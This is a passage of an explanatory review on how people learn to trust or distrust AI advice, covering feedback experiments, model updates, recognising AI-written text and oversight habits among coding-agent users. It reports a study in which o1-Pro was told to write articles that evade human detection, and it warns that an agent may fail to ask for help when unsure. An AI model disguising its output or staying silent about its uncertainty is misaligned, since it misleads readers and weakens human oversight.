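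Feedback taught people how much to trust the adviser, but not necessarily which of its claims to believe. In Experiment 3, people for whom the AI had been right in all four earlier conversations had the best reason to trust it, and they were also the ones it most often talked out of a correct answer. In Experiment 1, where the final advice was true for about half of the participants, people switched answers after 82% of the false arguments and 76% of the true ones. They had learned about the AI's average accuracy, as user B had, but showed no sign of telling its good advice from its bad.

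People's prior knowledge affected how well they could tell true arguments from false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record could not have influenced the result. They estimate that people who were 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one, compared with about 1 point for people who were 50% sure. Users mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is when they are least able to spot a false argument.

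Trust in the AI was high from the beginning. In Experiment 4, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. After four conversations in which the AI was always right, 90% switched to the AI's answer, which is not significantly higher than 83%. This comparison is slightly biased against finding growth in trust, because the AI defended a true answer in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones. When an exploratory analysis matched the first and last conversations on whether the AI's answer was true, switching rose from 74% to 90%. Trust may therefore grow somewhat, but because it started high, it had much more room to fall. In Experiment 1, an AI that was right half the time persuaded 77% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth.

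People's opinions of the adviser changed more than their behaviour did. In Experiment 1, people whose AI had always been wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% followed its advice on the last question. In Experiment 2, people without feedback suspected that the AI with the perfect record made fewer errors than the others, but they relied on all of them equally. Opinions and behaviour also differed in the first conversations of Experiment 3. Without feedback, people who disagreed with the AI accepted 81% of its true answers and only 48% of its false ones, but they did not conclude that it was unreliable.

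The students in Experiment 3 who saw a one-line hint from an AI instead of talking to it learned from feedback in much the same way. A quarter of them followed a false hint from an AI that had always been right, compared with 6% when the AI had always been wrong. People apparently don't need to talk to an AI to learn how reliable it is. Conversation mainly makes its advice more persuasive, whether the advice is good or bad.

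### Why feedback matters so much

In Li and Steyvers' model, the user can't update b or w without an outcome. A user who never learns whether the AI was right can only use their own opinion instead, counting agreement as a success and disagreement as a failure. How well this works depends on what the user knows.

If a user and an AI make their mistakes independently on yes-or-no questions, a user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 82% of questions and with a 60% accurate AI on 58%. After a few dozen questions, this user could probably tell which AI was better. A user who is right half the time will agree with each AI on half of the questions, so the rate of agreement won't help them tell which is better.

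The participants who got no feedback resembled the second user. On their own, they got 65% of the city photographs and about half of the reasoning questions right, and few laypeople can diagnose skin lesions. Jones and colleagues also deliberately removed any information that agreement could give. In the first four conversations, each participant had been wrong exactly twice, and the AI agreed with them exactly twice. In earlier research by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung, people could sometimes tell good human advisers from bad ones without feedback, partly by using what they already knew. The experiments therefore suggest that an experienced accountant would learn little about a chatbot's reliability on unfamiliar tax rules, but they don't show that the accountant would miss repeated errors on familiar ones.

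Even with feedback, people may adjust slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and images. Participants learned after every answer whether the AI had been right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence.

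In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the estimates people reported after feedback were exactly the same as their previous ones. People were more likely to change their estimates after bigger surprises. When they did, they changed them on average by nearly as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, but this average excludes the cases in which people ignored the evidence.

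Some participants whose reports stayed the same may have changed their minds slightly. Suppose a user thinks an AI is 70% accurate and gives that belief the weight of ten observed answers. By the formula that Biswas and colleagues used, which has the same form as Trattner's, one more right answer should raise the estimate from 7/10 to 8/11, or 73%. Few people would bother to move a slider by three points. But rounding probably doesn't explain all the unchanged reports, because a wrong answer should lower the estimate to 7/11, or 64%, and small changes should add up over ten questions. Participants whose reports never changed were about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and end of a task, while the others' average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

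Feedback seems to affect how much people rely on an AI more than explanations do. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports two experiments in which people moved their own predictions further towards the AI's when they were told the outcomes. Explanations of how the AI worked had a smaller effect, which depended on how the researchers analysed the data. These results don't show that feedback improved people's judgment, because moving towards an AI's predictions helps only if those predictions are good.

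The experiments produced consistent results about feedback partly because they made it easy to use. Participants learned the outcome within seconds, nobody disputed it, and they saw many errors. The AI got half the answers wrong in Li and Steyvers' experiment, and 30% in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game even without the extra mistakes. The adviser that was never right helps test whether people respond to failure at all, but few real users would keep such a tool for long.

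People might learn much less when errors are rare. An office worker whose chatbot is right 99% of the time sees long runs of successes, and in the worked example a single success was enough to restore trust in highly confident answers. But the learning rates in that example come from an AI that was wrong half the time, so they may not apply to a more reliable one. The slow recovery of bets in the 2023 study also suggests that a cluster of mistakes can have a longer effect. None of these experiments tested a single mistake after hundreds of right answers, when the first-failure effect would matter most.

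The sessions were also short. The betting game took about seven minutes, and people in Jones and colleagues' experiments had only five brief conversations with the adviser. No one knows whether the people who learned to discount an overconfident AI would still do so a week later. The tasks were artificial too. Jones and colleagues did not pay for correct answers, so participants may have accepted advice they would have questioned if mistakes had had consequences.

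### What users have to relearn after an update

A user can learn when to trust an AI and then lose the benefit when the developer changes the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are safe to follow. A new version raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so it is now dangerous for the doctor to rely on what they learned.

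They tested this with an online game of 150 rounds. In each round, an AI called Marvin labeled an object as defective or not. Players could accept the label, which earned 4¢ if it was right and cost 16¢ if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves with a tool, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. But its mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square, which players could learn from their scores.

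After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the update only removed mistakes, so Marvin was still wrong about small blue squares but now right about large ones. For others, it also introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin used to get right. Players who got the first kind of update scored higher than before. Those who got the second kind did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, until they learned the new pattern.

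A better AI can produce a worse result. A player who knows the original pattern accepts 80 answers in every 100, all of them right, and earns 320¢. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 15 of the updated Marvin's mistakes are on objects where the player trusts it. A player who keeps to the old rule still accepts 80 answers, but now 65 are right and 15 are wrong, which earns 260¢ − 240¢ = 20¢. The player would soon notice from the new losses that something had changed. But a player who keeps avoiding blue squares scores zero on them whether or not Marvin is right, so they can't learn from the score that Marvin's answers about blue squares have become safe to accept.

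The same thing could happen with stated confidence. By the end of Li and Steyvers' experiment, the average user of the overconfident AI had a b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8. If the developer then fixed the confidence scores so that answers marked 60% were right 60% of the time, this user would still treat those answers as 32% likely to be right. The user would reject most of them until further feedback corrected the habit.

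Such disruptive updates may be common unless developers try to avoid them. Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, then retrained them on 25 times as much data. The new models were more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new mistakes during training raised compatibility and, up to a point, reduced accuracy only a little. These were small classifiers from 2019, so the figures don't carry over to chatbots, whose users also ask a far wider range of questions.

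In the game, players could see from Marvin's scores that their old rule had stopped working. Office workers who get no such feedback may keep using a rule that no longer works. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in finding out how a new version differs from the old one, and warns that people may defer to the new version simply because it is newer. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) offers some evidence for this, citing research by Zhang and others in which users often went on trusting an AI after an update had made it worse.

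That paper also cites a study by Pareek and others in which just telling users that a model had been updated helped repair their trust after failures. But more trust is useful only if the update has fixed the problem, and users can't learn from such a notice which of their old rules to drop. A notice that the new version makes more mistakes on elderly patients would help the doctor more.

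## Tests of whether people learn to recognise AI-written text

Updates can change how an AI writes as well as where it makes mistakes. Regular users learn the words and sentence patterns a chatbot often uses, and may start noticing them in essays and articles by unknown authors. To test how well people use these cues, researchers mix human and AI texts and ask people to tell them apart.

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-presentations and were right 50–52% of the time. University lecturers, who judge writing as part of their job, do only slightly better. In a test covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

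### Frequent users who were rarely fooled

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that a few people do far better. They paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American publications, and an AI wrote the other half to fit the same titles and subtitles. The readers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision. They received no feedback.

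Four of the readers had never used language models or had used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. Five others, who often used AI for writing and editing, caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only 3% of the human ones. Treating each group as a single person gives a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. The two groups' average confidence differed much less, at 4.0 and 4.4.

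The five frequent users then read four more batches, bringing the total to 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, but individual results varied widely.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, told to evade detection | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| Reader 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
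| Reader 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Reader 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Reader 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |

The first five columns of figures give the share of AI articles that each reader caught. Reader 5, the most accurate, made 12 mistakes in 300 articles, and Reader 3 made 64. The majority vote was more accurate than any single reader because the readers tended to make different mistakes. If five independent readers were each right 91% of the time, the average here, their majority vote would be wrong about twice in 300 articles. People usually read alone, so the individual results are a better guide to what an experienced user can do.

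Paraphrasing hardly affected the readers' ability to spot AI-written articles. When GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence, the readers still caught 95% of them on average. The same paraphrasing cut the catch rate of Binoculars, an open-source detection program, from 100% to 60%.

The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. They looked for words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", lists of exactly three things and vaguely optimistic endings. The less experienced group often looked for the wrong things. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought humans made fewer grammatical errors than AI, when the opposite was true.

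The frequent users did not all know the same cues. Only one noticed the names the AIs gave people in their articles, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah.

### Did using AI create the skill?

Russell and colleagues chose their frequent users for being good at the task. Only one of their first five readers did well, and that person edited AI text every day. They then recruited ten more people who often used AI and had a background in editing or writing, and gave them five difficult articles. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full batch of 60, and four of those five reached the required 90%.

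Guessing would almost never produce a score of 54 out of 60, and the four later batches contained new articles, so the skill is real. But six of the ten recruits did not qualify, so the study shows that some frequent users are excellent detectors but does not show that most are.

The study also can't show that using AI made people good at spotting its text. People who are sensitive to style may be more likely to take up editing AI text, and may have been good at spotting it from the start. Neither daily AI use nor working with words was enough by itself, because one of the four poor detectors used AI every day, though not for writing, and the other three did jobs such as copywriting, editing and tutoring. The combination of the two is a plausible cause, but four people are too few to settle the matter. A proper test would randomly assign novices to write with AI for some months.

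Larger samples give little evidence that using language models generally makes people better at recognising AI-written text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 254 Czech speakers in which those who used language models more often were no better at recognising AI-written text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) summarises research by Chein and others in which greater exposure to a mixture of human and AI content online did not help either, and may have made AI text seem more human.

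The type of use could explain the difference. People who ask a chatbot for drafts know that AI wrote them, and an editor can compare those drafts with human prose all day. People scrolling through social media see plenty of AI text but seldom learn which posts are AI-written. Milička and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI but not what they used it for. Their participants also saw only about 100 words of each text, while the articles in the other study typically ran to 600 words or more.

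### Training with feedback

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, *Real or Fake Text?* by Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues studied students playing an online game with text from GPT-2 and another early model. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A human had written the beginning, and in most rounds an AI took over at some point. Players said where they thought the AI had taken over, then saw who had written each sentence. They picked the exact sentence 23% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

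The students came from two sections of a university course, and only one section improved. Students in that section earned course credit in proportion to their scores and had a detailed guide to the models' typical errors. The more rounds they had played, the better they scored (a correlation of 0.42). Students in the other section earned the same credit whatever their score, had only basic instructions, and showed no improvement (a correlation of −0.06). Because the same section had both the incentive and the guide, we can't tell which one mattered. Both sections saw the correct answers, so feedback alone was apparently not enough for students to improve.

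Training people to recognise AI-written text became harder as models improved. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and others tried several kinds of brief training on text from GPT-3, but accuracy reached only about 55%. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes a somewhat better result among teachers of English as a second language, whose accuracy on student essays rose from 61% to 67% after brief exposure and some self-training.

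Milička and colleagues ran a stronger test of feedback because they assigned it at random. Each participant saw 17 pairs of short passages, one by GPT-4o and one by a person, both continuing the same original text. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, and the others 55.4%. Accuracy rose during the session only in the feedback group. The researchers' estimated trend implies a rise from roughly 55% to 75%, though accuracy varied erratically from pair to pair.

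The gain reflects better discrimination, because every pair contained one text of each kind and participants couldn't score higher just by calling more texts AI. The gain is still modest, with discrimination (d′), calculated as √2 × z(share correct) for a choice between two texts, at 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without.

Feedback changed how participants' confidence related to their accuracy, but not their average confidence, which was 4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without. Without feedback, people were less often right the surer they felt, and those who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time. With feedback, people who felt very sure were right more often than the rest, but the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The evidence that feedback removes false certainty is therefore stronger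 than the evidence that it teaches people when to be certain.

People can also lose confidence without feedback. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, had 697 people judge tweets by humans and by GPT-3. Participants' average confidence in telling the two apart fell from about 2.7 to 1.7 out of 5 during the test, before they saw their results. The drop was justified, because they had been right half the time.

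In the Czech experiment, feedback also partly corrected a mistaken belief about readability. Participants found the AI's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that a human had written the easier one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human text seemed easier as when the AI's did. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high. People had learned to give readability less weight, but they still tended to treat it as a sign of human writing. Li and Steyvers' participants had similar trouble reversing a familiar cue.

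*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 news items and less accurate after about 30, and attributes the decline to fatigue. This is weak evidence of either learning or fatigue. An AI had written about 98% of the items, so anyone who started answering "machine" more often would have seemed to improve. The paper's figures also conflict, because 1,054 people judging at least five items each would have made over 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

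### How stylistic cues go stale

A stylistic cue is valid only while AIs and people write differently. Suppose a word appears in 40% of AI articles and 2% of human ones, and an AI wrote half the articles someone reads. An article containing the word then has a 95% chance of being by an AI. If the developer retrains the model so that it uses the word in only 10% of its articles, and human writers pick the word up from AI text and use it in 8% of theirs, the chance falls to 56%. A reader who learned the old value and gets no feedback will still be almost certain that an AI wrote the article.

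Two of the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study struggled when the model changed. Reader 2 relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had never used Claude. In the Claude batch, this reader missed a fifth of the AI articles and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. Reader 3 never mentioned formality when judging the Claude and paraphrased GPT-4o batches, but did so in two thirds of the explanations for the o1-Pro batch. Reader 3 took o1-Pro's frequent contractions and slang as signs of a human author and caught only 17% of its articles. Without feedback, Reader 3 could not find out that the cue was misleading.

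Writers can also deliberately remove the signs of AI writing. For the last batch, the researchers paid the five readers to list their clues, compiled a guidebook from them, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool someone using it. Reader 3 then caught none of the articles, but the other four still caught between 87% and 100%. They mentioned vocabulary less often and found other signs, such as the habit of giving people titles like "Dr." and "Prof."

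People who pick up AI phrasing can be falsely accused of using AI to write. When the frequent users mistook human articles for AI-written ones, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". If human writers use these words more as they read more AI text, such mistakes will become more common.

False accusations matter most when few texts are AI-written. If a teacher judged 100 essays, ten of them AI-written, as accurately as the less experienced readers judged articles, the teacher would catch about six of the ten and falsely accuse about 47 of the 90 honest students. A teacher as accurate as the frequent users would catch nine and falsely accuse three. Few of the falsely accused students could prove their innocence, so the teacher might never learn of the errors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a similar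 problem with Amazon reviewers who say that an AI wrote a book. Some may have recognised AI writing and others may be wrong, but the reviews don't show which.

Even recent studies provide little evidence about current models. Loth and colleagues published their results in 2026, but the newest model in their study was GPT-4o. Today's models may be harder for people to recognise, though their writing probably still has distinctive features. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), frontier models can identify a text's human or AI author from a single sample. But a program can use patterns that no reader notices, which have high cue validity but don't help someone reading unaided. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports that statistical analysis of style could identify AI-written Japanese text that people had difficulty recognising.

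### Recognising a machine and recognising a mistake

Chatbot users already know that an AI wrote the answer. The AI writes its right and wrong answers in much the same style, so recognising that style doesn't help users tell them apart. When readers don't know who wrote a text, recognising it as AI-written helps them judge whether it is true only if AI texts on that subject differ from human ones in how often they are false.

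Spitale and colleagues tested whether people could tell if a human or an AI wrote a tweet and whether it was true, using the same tweets for both. The tweets covered subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Humans and GPT-3 had each written equal numbers of true and false ones, so knowing the author would not have helped participants judge the truth. Participants could not tell the two sources apart, attributing 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of the human tweets to an AI (a d′ of zero). But they judged truth well, recognising 78% of the true tweets as true and 91% of the false ones as false (a d′ of about 2.1). They would probably have done worse at this on less familiar subjects, where they couldn't draw on what they already knew.

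A smaller study suggests that recognising AI-written text and judging its credibility are also separate in individuals. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave 99 students a conversation about exercise and mental health, written by GPT-4. The advice was accurate, moderately pseudoscientific or strongly pseudoscientific, and students rated its credibility at 5.3, 3.7 and 3.4 out of 7, respectively. Overall, 62% recognised that an AI was involved, but recognising this was unrelated to how credible they found the advice. However, each student read only one conversation, which is too little to measure anyone's skill at either task.

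Loth and colleagues also asked people to judge authorship and truth separately. People who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate on both, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.29. A general habit of careful reading might help with both tasks, but the problems with the data make this weak evidence. None of the three studies trained people to recognise AI writing and then tested whether they got better at finding errors.

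Other experiments can't separate recognising AI-written text from spotting false claims. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), the true stories were real news and the false ones came from GPT-4o, so a participant who noticed an AI's style would have got the same score as one who noticed a false claim.

Recognising AI text and finding its errors are overlapping skills when the sign of AI is itself a mistake. Players of the GPT-2 game could spot an AI's recipe because it called for stirring in cream that wasn't among the ingredients. Readers in Russell and colleagues' study often mentioned quotations that sounded fake, and an invented quotation is a factual error. Learning to look for such mistakes should also help people find errors. Learning stylistic signs, such as the overuse of "crucial", should not help with this, and these are likely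 to make up more of the remaining signs as models make fewer obvious mistakes.

Suspecting that an AI wrote something can also make people more sceptical without making them more discerning. In an experiment by Köbis and Mossink, cited by Rządeczka and colleagues, warning people that a text might be by an AI reduced their trust in what they read but did not improve their ability to identify AI texts. A user who distrusts AI-sounding prose in this way will reject some wrong answers, along with many right ones.

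## Observation of real use over weeks, months and years

Most of the experiments described so far were too short to show what happens in everyday use. Companies that run AI systems keep records of such use, and some researchers have followed drivers, doctors and office workers for weeks or longer. These observers see real habits, but they seldom know which outputs were wrong. They also can't control how much each person uses a system or who gives it up.

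### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by how many sessions they had completed. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they switched on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while those with far more sessions interrupted it in around 9%.

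Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee an AI agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to step in later. Experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong, and they may have developed better instincts for when that happens. On this reading, experience improves judgment because users give less attention to harmless steps and more to doubtful ones.

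The figures fit that account, but they could look much the same if users had learned nothing about the agent, because experienced users may give it harder tasks. On complex tasks, people interrupt more often but also approve fewer steps by hand, since confirming 200 actions one by one is tedious. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Harder tasks could therefore raise both auto-approval and interruptions. The work did become more ambitious. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates, from the prices of similar freelance jobs, that the value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. But this trend covers all users, so it doesn't show that individuals took on harder work as they gained experience.

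Turns may also have become longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. If people interrupted the agent at the same rate per minute, but their turns became 1.8 times as long, the share of turns they interrupted would rise from 5% to about 9%.

Auto-approval changes how people object. Someone who approves each step can refuse one when the agent asks, but someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt. If newcomers and veterans interrupted equally often within each type of session, an increase in auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% could raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others (assuming equally many turns per session). So large a gap seems unlikely, so the change of setting probably explains only part of the rise in interruptions.

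Better models would also encourage people to stop approving each step. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A user's 750th session often uses a newer model than their first, so they may be right to trust the agent more even if they haven't become better at telling its good work from its bad.

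Finally, the veterans are an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who disliked the agent, or didn't trust it enough to let it work unsupervised, had probably stopped using it long before 750 sessions. Dropout alone could double the auto-approval rate, even if nobody changed their habits. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 newcomers always auto-approve and the other 800 never do. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second stay for 750 sessions, 60 of the remaining 140 auto-approve, which raises the rate from 20% to 43%.

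| Explanation | Auto-approval | Interruptions | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn to monitor | Rises | Rise | Interruptions fall more and more on turns that contain errors |
| Harder tasks | Rises | Rise | Newcomers and veterans behave alike on equally hard tasks |
| Changed settings | Rises | Rise | A user's interruptions jump when they switch the prompts off |
| Better models | Rises | Fall | People who join later auto-approve more from the start |
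| Dropout | Rises | Rise or fall | People who reach 750 sessions already behaved this way in their first 50 |

Several of these explanations are probably true. Anthropic mentions harder tasks and the default setting, and warns that its user base was growing and changing.

Neither rate measures whether users caught the agent's errors. Suppose ten turns in every hundred contain a serious mistake. A veteran who interrupts nine of the hundred may have caught nine mistakes or none. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix holds at every level of experience, interruptions to supply context or corrections rise with experience from 1.6 to 2.9 per hundred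 turns. That may be an improvement, but nobody can calculate d′ without a count of the errors that users missed. Anthropic could count misses in its test with 1,053 hired testers because it had planted the dangerous commands itself.

A user who no longer approves each step also depends more on the agent to ask when it is unsure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Both its questions and its silence are AI cues, and an experienced user may come to read silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, so users may trust its silence more than they should.

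Knowledge of the task may help users more than long practice with the tool. In the Anthropic study of task values, a language model read about 400,000 sessions and rated how expert each user seemed at the task. Novices' sessions reached a verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' sessions reached a verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

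The link between expertise and success is partly circular, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice. The rating also doesn't measure how long someone has used AI, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must follow could earn the top rating on their first day using it. Still, the result suggests that people recover from an agent's failures more easily when they know what correct output looks like.

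### Following people for months and years

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing the same people repeatedly. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) set out to do this in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months, asking how they used AI and whether they could check its answers.

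| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Use AI for difficult problems | 52.4% | 52.8% | 73.9% |
| Could check a simple answer | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Could check a difficult answer | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Could check a complex answer | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

The table is weak evidence that people came to depend on AI for difficult problems while losing the ability to check its answers. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people left while others joined, so the table partly compares different people. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the other two. For difficult answers, the first and last percentages correspond to only about 18 of 21 people and 15 of 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

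Even a real fall in these self-ratings would not necessarily mean that people had become worse at checking ChatGPT's answers. Someone who has spent six months trying to check them may have learned how hard it is, so their confidence could have become lower and more accurate while their ability stayed the same or improved. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested whether people could find errors in an AI's solutions.

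They did find some misplaced confidence. In the last wave, 93.8% of those who rated ChatGPT's solution to the hardest test problem, which involved maximising a profit under constraints, thought it was correct, but only 47.8% of submitted answers were correct. These percentages match 15 of 16 people and 11 of 23, so they probably describe different groups, and the 46-point gap overstates the error. Still, if only 11 people had the right answer, at least four of the 15 confident ones were wrong.

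Such errors could become harder to find because the share of respondents who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52.4% to 69.6%. Asking a chatbot to check a chatbot's work gives some feedback, but the checker may make the same mistake. More reassuringly, the share who reported searching the internet before turning to ChatGPT on hard problems rose from 14.3% to 39.1%. Searching first gives them something to compare ChatGPT's answer with.

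Far fewer studies look at people with several years of experience. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system daily for years, some since its introduction. The experts could describe the system's flaws clearly and had come to trust it anyway. Trust and awareness of error can evidently grow together, which a single question about trust would miss. Inconsistency weakened the experts' trust. This included frequent attempts to improve the system, because each change made it harder to understand and control. Bansal and colleagues produced the same difficulty with updates in their game.

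The experts also overrode planning decisions that they knew to be correct, because they disagreed with the aim of the advice and wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. A researcher who counted only how often they followed the AI would have recorded these cases as failures to recognise good advice. Usage records rarely contain people's reasons, so researchers usually can't tell from them whether someone misjudged the advice or disagreed with its aim.

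Interviews capture people's reasons for trusting or distrusting a system, but they rely on people's own accounts of how their trust developed. They also leave out anyone who had given up on the system or changed jobs. The experts could name the system's weaknesses, but nobody tested whether they could identify its wrong plans better than a newcomer could.

People who use the same tool for the same length of time can also learn different amounts from it, so years of use are a poor measure of what someone has had the chance to learn. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of chess players who received feedback from an AI. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use the feedback. Because the players chose for themselves, keener or more talented players may have chosen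 the better method, so others might gain less by copying them.

### A month of help with false news

In the MIT study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested the same people over a month. They recruited 105 people online, of whom 67 finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Participants discussed these items with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. In the same session, they then judged four new items without the AI.

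Talking to the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. When people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. This decline drew attention, but on the items people judged at the start of each session, before talking to the AI that day, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people did badly just after using the AI.

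Something within the sessions probably caused much of the larger drop. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and people may have been tired or bored by the end, especially the third time. They may also have relaxed after the AI had done the hard work. Rani and colleagues mention dependency and fatigue, and acknowledge that they had no comparison group that did the same task for a month without AI. Such a group would also have shown whether the later items were harder.

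After using the AI, people's accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real ones barely changed. This looks more like a decline in their ability to tell real from fake than a greater readiness to believe everything. If they had become readier to believe everything, they should have accepted more of the real items too, unless they were already accepting nearly all of them.

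But people may have lost the ability to recognise false news, which is different from the ability to recognise bad advice. The researchers had tested GPT-4o on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so its advice in the study should almost always have been right. Participants had no errors to learn from and good reason to agree more as time went on. Their agreement with the AI, measured by counting key phrases, rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month. This increase would have been worrying if the AI had been unreliable.

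Participants gave mixed reports of what they had learned. The researchers placed 18 of the 67 in a group whose confidence in the AI grew. One member of this group said in week 0 that the AI had taught them nothing, but by week 4 credited it with teaching them to compare sources. Others described becoming passive while the AI checked the stories for them. The categories are not clear-cut, since the researchers use the same remarks from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. Participants as a whole did not get better at judging news on their own, so a participant's sense of having learned was not good evidence of learning.

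The AI's conversational style may have affected how well people later did on fake items without it. They tended to do better if the AI had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29) and worse if it had asked how confident they were (−0.42). But Rani and colleagues examined up to 21 conversational strategies, and with so many comparisons a few are likely to look significant by chance. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a questioning AI or a persuading one would be a much better test.

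### Drivers who learned the reminders

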